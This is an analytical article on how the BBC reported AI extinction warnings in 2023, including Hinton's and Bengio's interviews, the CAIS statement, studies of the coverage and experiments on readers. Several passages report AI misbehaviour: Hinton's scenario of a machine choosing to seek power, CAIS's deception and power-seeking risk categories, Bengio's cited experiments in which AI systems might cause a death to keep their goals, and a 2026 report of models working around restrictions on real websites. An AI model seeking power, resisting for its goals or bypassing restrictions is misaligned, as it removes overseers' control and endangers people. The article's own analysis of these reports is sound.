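# BBC coverage of AI extinction warnings, May to June 2023

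## The warnings and how the BBC reported them

In May 2023 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) reported two warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) from people who had helped to build it. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC as he left Google that some of the technology's dangers were "quite scary". On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of three leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The BBC reported the statement online, on television and on radio within the week, along with other researchers' objections and the British government's reply.

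The BBC is the United Kingdom's national broadcaster. Households fund most of its domestic work through an annual licence fee, and its royal charter obliges it to report the news impartially. Most British adults use some part of it every week, so many people first met the idea that AI could cause human extinction in the BBC's wording.

OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes answers to typed questions, in November 2022, and by early February it had more than 100 million users. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its concerns range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete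 and replace us". The signatories of this "pause letter" wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They said they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general. More than 31,000 people have signed, including the businessman Elon Musk.

Journalists often call Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers" of AI. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units, by using examples to strengthen or weaken the connections between the units. Hinton, then 75, was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes him as a former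 vice president and engineering fellow at Google. Bengio founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and signed the pause letter on 29 March, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records. LeCun taught at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. By that spring the three no longer agreed. Bengio wanted a pause, Hinton was alarmed but did not want one, and LeCun thought the alarm overblown.

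### The Hinton interview

Hinton announced his resignation through the New York Times and said that he now regretted his work. He spoke to the BBC the same day, Monday 1 May, and said that he could "just speak freely" about the dangers, which the BBC quoted to introduce its video of the interview. Taylor (2023), in Fortune, dated the interview to Tuesday. That can hardly be right, because Radio New Zealand had the BBC's story online, as *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), at 2:07 pm local time on 2 May, just after 3:00 am in London.

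The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* gives the fullest account. Hinton said GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person and, although it reasoned less well, could already do "simple reasoning" and was improving fast. As far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but "they soon may be".

Hinton then explained how a chatbot comes to know so much. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. These numbers can be copied exactly, so engineers can run the same weights on thousands of machines. They can train each copy on different material and then combine the changes to the weights, so that every copy gains what any one of them has learned. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them finds out. People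 can't copy the connections in their brains, so they have to share what they learn by talking, writing or teaching, which is slow and loses a lot.

In 2023, the pooling Hinton described took place while a company was training a model. The weights then stayed fixed while the public used it, so ChatGPT did not learn from one user's conversation and pass the lesson straight to the next, as a reader might assume. Hinton's point still holds, because a model gets its knowledge in training. It had also changed his mind. Brown reports that Hinton left Google partly because he had come to see the relation between human and digital intelligence differently. Hinton returned to the advantages of digital intelligence in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, adding that "nobody really knows what's going to happen".

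When the BBC asked Hinton what he had meant by "bad actors" in the New York Times, he described how a knowledgeable machine could become dangerous. Suppose, he said, that someone like Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, which are intermediate aims a system sets itself in order to get a larger job done. More money, access or control over events helps with very many jobs, so a machine that is free to choose its own sub-goals could well arrive at "I need to get more power" without anyone programming that in. Hinton called the case "a kind of worst-case scenario" and "a nightmare scenario".

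He offered the scenario as a sketch. He did not tell the BBC how a power-seeking robot would get power, or why people could not take it away again, and the article does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Other outlets were less careful with the scenario. In Taylor's version, chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power, which replaces the robots with chatbots and omits the dictator who set them loose.

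Hinton's phrase "quite scary" was repeated more widely than anything else he said, but what it referred to changed between reports. In RNZ's copy, he says of the dangers in general that "some of them are quite scary". The BBC's fuller article applied the phrase to the dangers of AI chatbots, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* repeated it in that narrower sense.

Those two words leave out most of Hinton's position, which was much milder than one might expect from a man who had just quit Google and issued a warning. He told the BBC that "in the shorter term" he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks, and concluded, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff." If everybody in the United States stopped, he said, China would take a big lead. He described himself as an expert on the science, not policy, and left it to governments to make sure that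 developers thought hard about how to stop AI "going rogue". These views are consistent with his warning because he expected the benefits sooner than the danger.

Hinton did not leave Google in protest. He called the company "very responsible" and said that his praise would be more credible once he no longer worked there. His age was also one of his reasons for leaving. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that on Twitter he denied leaving to criticise Google and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company.

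RNZ's copy is probably an early version of the BBC's story. It includes the Putin scenario and Hinton's praise for Google, but lacks the passage on shared weights, the expected benefits of AI and his opposition to halting its development. The BBC may have added these later on 2 May, though RNZ's editors could also have cut them for length.

The BBC's article ends with a few explanatory paragraphs in which the BBC goes further than Hinton did. It describes "the rise of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and gives ChatGPT as the example. Most researchers reserve that term for a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, which ChatGPT could not do in May 2023. The last line describes the reader as aboard "a speeding train" that may one day start building its own tracks. Earlier, the article quotes a more measured view from Matt Clifford, chairman of the UK's Advanced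 Research and Invention Agency, who saw "an enormous upside" and wanted heavy and urgent investment in safety.

### The 22-word statement

The BBC's coverage of these warnings first mentioned extinction four weeks later, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The full statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the preamble is more than twice as long. The preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion and show those who share the concern how many others do.

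David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed limiting the statement to one sentence, hoping that more people would agree with it than with a long letter. The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen, and proposes no policy. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Hinton, who opposed a pause, could therefore both sign it, as could the head of a company that intended to train a larger model the following year.

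The heads of three AI companies signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; executives from Microsoft and Google; and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked each name by email or personal contact. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, as the CAIS *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions, and neither did LeCun.

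The title of the release announcing the one-sentence statement puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed to a weaker claim, that reducing the risk deserves priority alongside the effort to prevent nuclear war. A person could accept that claim while considering extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war. The body of the release is more measured. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, lists malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world is already grappling with, and asks governments and industry to address future risks as well.

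### The report of 30 May

Chris Vallance, a technology reporter, wrote the BBC's online story, under the headline *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear in the first sentence. Readers then came to the statement itself, to a single line noting that others thought the fears overblown, and to the names of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as supporters. After that Vallance set out four disaster scenarios from the CAIS website:

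- People could turn AI into a weapon. Software that helps chemists find new drugs, for instance, might help them design chemical weapons.
- AI-generated misinformation could destabilise society and damage its ability to make decisions together.
- Control of AI could pass into fewer and fewer hands, and a regime that held it could enforce its values through surveillance and censorship.
- People could become so dependent on machines that they lose the ability to run their own affairs, as in the film *Wall-E*. CAIS called this "enfeeblement".

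CAIS listed eight categories of risk on its site. The four that Vallance included all involve people misusing AI or relying on it too heavily. The other four were proxy gaming (a system pursues a flawed measure of what its makers wanted), emergent goals, deception and power-seeking. In those, the danger comes from the system's own behaviour, and Hinton had described power-seeking to the BBC on 1 May. A reader who had missed the Hinton interview would have learned from Vallance's list that AI could end humanity, but not the argument that most worried many of the signatories.

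The list also doesn't fit its headline well. In a commentary carried by Gizmodo, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini went through the CAIS categories and found it unclear how any of them except weaponisation could lead to human extinction. He thought those who made the claim should explain how. He seems to be right about three of the BBC's four scenarios. Everyone could still be alive in a world of permanent censorship, or in one where people can no longer look after themselves. Such a world would be an existential risk in the wider sense of the term, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

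Vallance next introduced Hinton and Bengio as signatories, then turned to the critics, starting with LeCun. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford followed, both more concerned with the harm AI systems already do. Vallance then included Hendrycks's reply that nobody needs to choose between present and future risks. As background, he described the pause letter and OpenAI's suggestion that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might one day need an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. He ended with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's assurance that the government was looking carefully at the matter.

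### On television and radio

Well before either warning, the BBC had discussed whether AI meant "the end of humanity or the next evolutionary step", in a programme that the University of Edinburgh lists as BBC Scotland's *Moral Maze*. Its blurb included the claim that the war of the robots had begun. The blurb also puts the death of Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, in the previous week, so the programme dates from the end of March or the first days of April.

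Three broadcasts about the CAIS statement have left a usable record:

- **30 May, 20:06 GMT, *Newshour*, BBC World Service.** The item shared the programme with the search for four children after a plane crash in the Colombian jungle and a new security law in Macau. The programme page, BBC World Service's *AI could usher 'human extinction'* (2023), has no presenter or guests on it.
- **30 May or the days just after, BBC News channel.** The presenter, whom a guest addresses as Ben, had interviewed Stephanie Hare, a researcher in technology ethics, and discussed her answers with two panellists, Aisha and Victoria. The recording, BBC News' *AI could lead to extinction, experts warn*, is undated, but Ben mentions an AI-assisted antibiotic discovery as the previous week's news, and that story broke on 25 May.
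- **1 June, *BBC Inside Science*, Radio 4.** Gareth Mitchell presented. His guests were Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

The *Newshour* page says that, according to top experts, the threat from AI "is as great as" pandemics and nuclear war. This wording is close to the title of the CAIS press release but differs noticeably from the sentence the experts had signed.

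The discussion on the News channel lasted about seven minutes and hardly touched on extinction. Hare granted that the signatories were serious people but said they were still building the technology and raising money for it, which she called "not really a mitigation strategy". She wanted the public to think about discrimination, misinformation and election interference as well as long-term risks. When Ben asked Aisha whether the warning was "just scaremongering", she said politicians should heed it. She also said AI might help to read cancer scans, and argued that regulators would have to draw on the companies' expertise because government departments had none of their own. Ben then picked up Hare's point and asked Victoria whether the signatories should just stop if they were that worried. She called it a good point but did not really answer it. She said that while working for the US Department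 of Energy around 2019 and 2020, she had heard that AI was "years and years away" from playing a working part in society, and that it was now arriving without the law or ethics to deal with it. She came closest to discussing extinction at the very end, when she asked for safeguards in case AI became a force that people could no longer control. No signatory took part in the discussion, and nobody explained how AI might kill everyone.

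BBC Radio 4's *AI and human extinction* featured two academics who study language and the social effects of AI. The BBC promised that the episode would settle whether the concerns were justified or "overblown scaremongering", and whether listeners should prepare for "a Terminator-style takeover". One of the guests, Emily Bender, did not support the pause letter, although the first work cited in its notes is a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. The 28-minute episode also covered wildflower meadows and the DNA of a famous sled dog.

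A search of programme pages and guests' own sites found no record of a segment on the statement on *Newsnight*, BBC Two's late-evening current affairs programme, or *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme. This is weak evidence that there was none, since daily news programmes often leave little record of individual items. John Humphrys, who presented *Today* for more than thirty years, wrote in a YouGov column that week that the BBC had been leading its news programmes with the story and that the Daily Mail, The Times and The Guardian had put it on their front pages. He did not name the BBC programmes.

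## Whether the headlines and the balance of coverage were fair

Two people who signed the CAIS statement later objected to BBC headlines. Yoshua Bengio wrote that he had never said what a BBC headline of 31 May attributed to him. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, was surprised that the BBC and other outlets had read the sentence he signed as a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Other critics complain that extinction dominated the coverage as a whole, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the BBC's coverage in those weeks was about it.

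### The Bengio interview

The BBC published *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* the day after the CAIS statement. According to the article's first sentence, Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

He told the BBC that every company building powerful AI products should have to register so that governments could track and audit its work. He called this "the minimum thing we do" for other industries, such as aircraft, cars and medicines. He said people who work closely with the systems should have some kind of certificate and training in ethics, which he said computer scientists don't usually get. He did not want armed forces to have AI powers. He thought it was not too late to improve matters, and compared AI to climate change, where people have put too much carbon into the atmosphere but can still decide what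 to do now.

The headline included none of this and was about Bengio's feelings. It was based on his remark "You could say I feel lost." He immediately added that "you have to keep going", and that you have to engage, discuss and encourage others to think with you. The headline quoted only the word "lost". It omitted the resolve that followed and the phrase "you could say", which makes the remark tentative and may mean that he was accepting a word somebody had offered him. The link to his "life's work" comes from the BBC's paraphrase. Bengio does not say in the quotation what he feels lost about.

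Later that summer, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the headline was "a statement I never made". He said his actual words were a longer version of another quotation in the article, about how emotionally hard the moment was for people in the field. The BBC's quotation ended there, but in Bengio's version he adds that it is especially hard for someone who, like him, has built a career and an identity around doing something useful and good for society.

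Bengio's denial means either that the BBC misquoted him or that he said he felt lost but did not mean he felt lost about his life's work. The second seems more likely, though only the full recording could settle it. The BBC printed "You could say I feel lost" as a direct quotation from the start, and Bengio's post doesn't mention that sentence. The other line, which he confirms, is accurate but incomplete.

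Yoshua Bengio wrote that he had wanted to describe a change of mind about whether his research matched his values. He had studied the principles of intelligence since 1986, and for most of that time AI seemed so far from human abilities that he thought little about its misuse. A draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made him more aware of the danger of losing control of machines more capable than people, but he did not take in what the argument meant for his own career. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed over a month or two. He had spent more than two years on a method that might give such systems the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. He therefore cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and began to doubt that he should be rushing to add that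 reasoning.

A headline saying that Bengio was questioning his life's work would have been accurate. "Lost" suggests that he no longer knew what to do, but he had just told the BBC what he thought governments should do.

Fortune published a story based on the interview, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), online before noon in London the same day. The headline kept the words "You could say" but added the regret, which the BBC had attributed only to Hinton. Pringle opens by saying that all three "godfathers" are warning the industry to slow down, but later quotes LeCun asking why anyone should slow the progress of knowledge.

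News Sniffer, a website that stores successive versions of news stories, recorded nine changes to the BBC's article. The headline is identical in the first two versions and in the seventh and eighth, which are 14 days apart. By the seventh version, the BBC had added a definition of AI, news of planned European rules and a passage on "bad actors", in which Bengio worries about soldiers, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" getting hold of powerful systems. These additions came before the "lost" quotation, so readers had to read further to reach the words that qualified the headline.

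One early change improved the balance. In the first version, LeCun's view that apocalyptic warnings are overblown came near the end, after Elon Musk's remark that AI had a small chance of annihilating humanity and after Bengio's proposals for regulation. Thirty-two minutes later, editors had moved it up to follow the sentence on Hinton, which put the three prizewinners' positions together. The comments of Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who wanted attention on bias, predictive policing and misinformation, were near the end in both versions. The editors missed one mistake. The article says Hinton signed "the same warnings" as Bengio, but Hinton had not signed the pause letter.

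Bengio has not become less worried. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his recent views, though it updates an article Fortune first ran in October 2025, and the quotations date from then. Bengio said that building machines much smarter than people, with "preservation goals" of their own, would be like creating a competitor to humanity. He cited experiments as evidence that AI systems might cause a person's death if they had no other way to keep their goals. He expected major risks within five to ten years, possibly sooner, and considered even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that does not act on goals of its own and can help keep other systems safe.

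Fortune's headline wrongly applies the ten-year limit to extinction. In the article, Bengio gives those dates for "major risks" in general.

### "Could lead to extinction"

Schneier published his objection, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, on 1 June, two days after the statement came out. He quoted the New York Times and BBC headlines and called the coverage surprising. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He saw AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a danger that deserves serious attention but not panic, and had understood the statement to mean only that. Asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He did worry about catastrophes involving AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can expose every system of the same type.

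The signatories had called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", but the BBC's headline, in which experts "warn" that AI "could lead to extinction", described the danger rather than their recommendation.

There is still a strong case for the headline. Anyone who signs a call to reduce the risk of extinction from AI accepts that the risk exists, and therefore that AI could lead to extinction. "Could" is a weak claim that gives no probability, and the statement gave none either. The headline also attributes the claim to experts rather than presenting it as fact. CAIS had put extinction in the title of its own press release, so the BBC's emphasis was the one the organisers wanted. Schneier more or less conceded the point when he wrote that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

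The case against the headline is that people who read nothing else would have missed what was new on 30 May. Researchers had warned of extinction for years, but now the heads of the companies building the most powerful systems were asking governments to treat the risk as a priority. "Experts" is a loose word for a group that included executives with products to sell and scholars of climate and pandemics. "Warn" also suggests that the signatories agreed about how things might turn out, but people with quite different beliefs could sign the statement, as Schneier's case shows.

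On balance the headline was fair. It follows from the signatories' wording and is a little milder than the New York Times headline, in which AI "poses" the risk. Schneier's complaint is better directed at the statement, which was so short that he could sign it without believing its central premise. He was also one of several hundred signatories, and his post doesn't show how many others read the statement as he did. The stronger criticism is that the word "experts" obscured the companies' part in the story, though the BBC named two of the companies in its first sentence.

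### Whether extinction dominated the coverage

Four studies are relevant to the larger complaint. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) and *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, cover British newspapers up to the end of May 2023. *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News* (Lao and You) and *Media Representations of AI* (Leotescu, 2026) cover the BBC's website, but mostly at later dates.

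| Study | Material | Dates | BBC reports from May or June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | 671 headlines about AI | 1 January to 30 May 2023 | None identified |
| Horváthová | 196 newspaper articles mentioning existential risk, five of them read closely | 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 | None |
| Lao and You | 78 BBC articles about generative AI | March 2023 to January 2024, with nothing between 25 April and 14 September | None |
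| Leotescu | About 60 BBC articles about AI | December 2023 and January 2024 | None |

Roe and Perkins report the largest figure in favour of the complaint. They searched a news database for headlines containing "AI", "ChatGPT" and similar terms, then grouped them into themes that emerged as they read. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained AI or announced a product, 13% were about the benefits of AI, and 11% were about errors or misuse. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

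The 37% covers headlines about any severe harm or disruption still to come, not just extinction. The study's three examples include a Daily Mail headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk and an Independent headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation". The study doesn't report how many headlines were of each kind, and it acknowledges that sorting by human judgement can introduce bias. The BBC is not among the six outlets it names, and it groups every outlet with fewer than 20 articles as "other". Data collection stopped on the day CAIS published its statement, so the sample could include the first headlines about the statement but not the reaction to it.

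Horváthová searched newspapers for existential risk over nearly the same period as Roe and Perkins and got 423 results, of which 196 were relevant. The number of articles peaked in May. Her definition was broad enough to include autonomous weapons and AI "taking control", yet most of the 196 articles mentioned the subject only in passing, and relatively few made it their main topic. If most of the danger headlines that Roe and Perkins counted had been about extinction, she should have found many more articles devoted to it. The two samples were built differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that extinction was a minority theme even in the newspapers' most alarming coverage.

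Her conclusion that the press sensationalised existential risk is less well supported. It rests on five articles that she chose to represent the range of coverage, and one of them, from the Guardian, argues that the apocalypse isn't coming. She says openly that her politics are left-wing, that she opposes the focus on distant and abstract outcomes, and that she took up the subject because she had noticed the media's interest in apocalyptic futures. She also observes that the articles tend to quote an influential person on existential risk, say little about how it would come about, and move on to something else. The discussion on the BBC News channel went much the same way.

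The two studies of the BBC found that its AI coverage was mainly about subjects other than extinction. On 24 January 2024, Lao and You searched the BBC's website for "generative AI", the kind that produces text, images, sound or video. They got 290 results and removed videos, radio items, duplicates and unrelated stories, which left 78 articles. They then sorted the articles' content into categories, a method called content analysis. They listed eight risks, which did not include extinction: misuse, misinformation, copyright infringement, loss of creativity, loss of jobs, bias, false claims that products use AI, and environmental damage.

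At least one of the articles did mention the subject. The authors quote a BBC explainer in which Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's technology chief, calls bias a more pressing concern than "futuristic fears about an AI takeover". Their list shows which kinds of risk they picked out, not how much space each received. Their search term also favoured stories about chatbots and faked images over stories that just say "AI", as most reports of the extinction warnings did.

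Leotescu avoided that problem by taking written articles from the BBC's section on artificial intelligence. She counted 23 on research and development, 8 on particular tools, 6 on regulation and 5 on jobs. Many were hopeful local stories, such as one about a hospital in Ipswich using AI to detect lung cancer. Among the stories whose reader comments she discusses, one about faked videos in a general election drew the most comments, 1,756. She looked only at text, and her two months began more than half a year after the CAIS statement, when the BBC had different news to report.

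None of these studies measures all of the BBC's AI coverage in May and June 2023. That would require collecting every online story and broadcast item about AI from those weeks, counting how many led on extinction, and measuring how much time or space each gave to it. Without such a study, neither the claim that extinction dominated the BBC's coverage nor the BBC's best defence, that it was one story among many, is proven.

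Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, shows how much such counts depend on the search terms. She searched for articles that mentioned AI and the exact phrase "existential risk" and found about 200 in British newspapers since 2007, roughly as many as Horváthová found in six months with a longer list of terms. The earliest was about a BBC Four series, *Visions of the Future*. Her survey is a blog post that picks out prominent people and events without systematic coding, but it shows that the press had carried such warnings for years, including one that Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote for The Independent in 2014. She added the BBC's report of 30 May to her original collection by hand because she thought it summarised the dangers well, and she copied out its four scenarios.

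## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The critics the BBC quoted made three different claims. Yann LeCun and Arvind Narayanan thought the danger of extinction was unrealistic. Elizabeth Renieris, Sasha Luccioni and the European Union's Margrethe Vestager thought the harms AI already causes deserved more attention. Stephanie Hare said AI companies benefit when people discuss the future instead of the present.

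People often combine several claims into one distraction argument, that talk of extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, and the BBC's reports contain no evidence for or against it. Researchers have since tested part of it. In experiments, headlines about extinction did not reliably make people care less about present harms. The effect on newsrooms, funders and governments is much less certain.

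### Whether the danger is realistic

On 30 May, the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted LeCun's tweet that AI researchers mostly react to "these prophecies of doom" by face palming. Two weeks later, the BBC ran a separate story on his views. Its opening lines, reproduced in Eponymous Pickle's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't Destroy Jobs forever* (2023), quote him calling some experts' fears "preposterously ridiculous". He expected computers to become more intelligent than people, but not for many years, and said that anyone who realised a system was unsafe would not build it. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reported the same view from Paris that week, along with LeCun's prediction that large language models would be a passing fad, though they are still the basis of the strongest AI systems in late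 2026.

LeCun's remedy works only if developers recognise the danger in time and all of them then hold back. Hinton's worry about China taking the lead is a reason to doubt that they all would. They might also fail to recognise the danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The same researchers are unconvinced by safeguards that would apply only once a superintelligence exists, such as switching it off, because a system that far exceeded people at planning and persuasion could probably get round them. That objection does not apply to "Don't build it", which takes effect earlier.

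In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun still calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and says a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take jobs and end humanity. This objection concerns the warnings' effect on people who believe them rather than distraction from present harms.

Narayanan told the BBC that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise", and that talk of extinction had therefore distracted from near-term harms. He was speaking of the systems of early 2023, and does not seem to have withdrawn the remark. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard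 for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction.

Neither episode shows that AI could kill everyone, but the "nowhere near" remark is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Even then, it did not fully answer the warning, because Hinton and Bengio were mainly worried about systems that nobody had built yet.

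The philosopher Huw Price doubted that "unlikely" was a sufficient answer. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He used the example of commercial aviation, which has perhaps three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or about one in 10 million flights. He thought this rate might serve as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that threatened the human species.

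Taken to an extreme, this rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. Price accepts this but replies that the probabilities people have suggested for AI are far from tiny. He was criticising an editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", but his argument applies equally to LeCun. It shows only that the danger deserves discussion, not how much attention extinction should get compared with, say, a bank that unfairly refuses mortgages.

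### Present harms and the companies' interest

Renieris gave the BBC the longest list of present harms. She expected AI to increase the number of automated decisions that are biased or unfair and that the people affected cannot understand or contest. She also expected it to spread misinformation and deepen inequality. She said many AI tools "free ride" on text, art and music that people have made, and that the tools' creators had in effect moved wealth and power from the public to a few private companies.

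Renieris said only that she worried more about risks closer to the present. But Luccioni said in the BBC's article on Bengio that society should focus on "very concrete harms" rather than on a hypothetical risk to humanity.

Vestager spoke to the BBC in June, the day before the European Parliament was due to vote on the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence. In the BBC's *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU*, she accepted that a risk of extinction "may exist" but thought the likelihood "quite small". She was more concerned that a bank or a council's social services might use AI that treated people differently because of their gender, colour or postcode. The draft law put its strictest controls on this kind of use, including systems that decide who gets credit or housing.

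Price's rule counts against dismissing extinction just because it is improbable, but Vestager may still be right that discrimination is more pressing, since it is already happening. Her interview is also a small counterexample to the distraction argument. The extinction warnings prompted the comparison, and the BBC then ran a headline that put discrimination first.

Hare raised the question of motive, telling BBC News that if nobody talks about the risks that exist now, the companies "can carry on making money" while everyone thinks about things that may never happen. She also wanted people to discuss the long-term risks.

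Emily Bender is more hostile to the industry. The BBC Radio 4 listing for *Inside Science* doesn't include what she or Stephen Cave said, but both have published on the subject. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Bender and Alex Hanna complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories, or from academics with heavy industry funding, and that much of it is "junk science". One of their examples was a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. If Bender and Hanna are right, much of the evidence that AI is powerful enough to fear comes from the companies that supply it.

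A claim that benefits a company deserves checking, but the benefit does not make it false. Company interests also do not explain the warnings from Bengio, who was an academic, or Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the tactic would work, because a company that frightens politicians is likely to get more regulation.

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS told the BBC that present and future concerns "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems can help with many of tomorrow's. Price quotes an earlier paper by Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that makes the related point that decisions people make about a technology now can limit their choices later. A regulator that has learned to audit lending software, for instance, should be better prepared to audit more dangerous systems.

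### Experiments on readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in three online experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in all, and nobody took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

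Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they instead asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

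The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about existential risk, as one would expect. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effects of the same headlines on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected p-value |
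|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect. But researchers who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the correction is necessary. Only one of the seven changes remains significant after the correction, and it goes against the distraction argument. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing present harms.

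Only the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the argument. It narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. However, only the second experiment had British participants, so Hoes and Gilardi never repeated the test on the people most like the BBC's audience.

In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took existential risk to mean that everyone would die.

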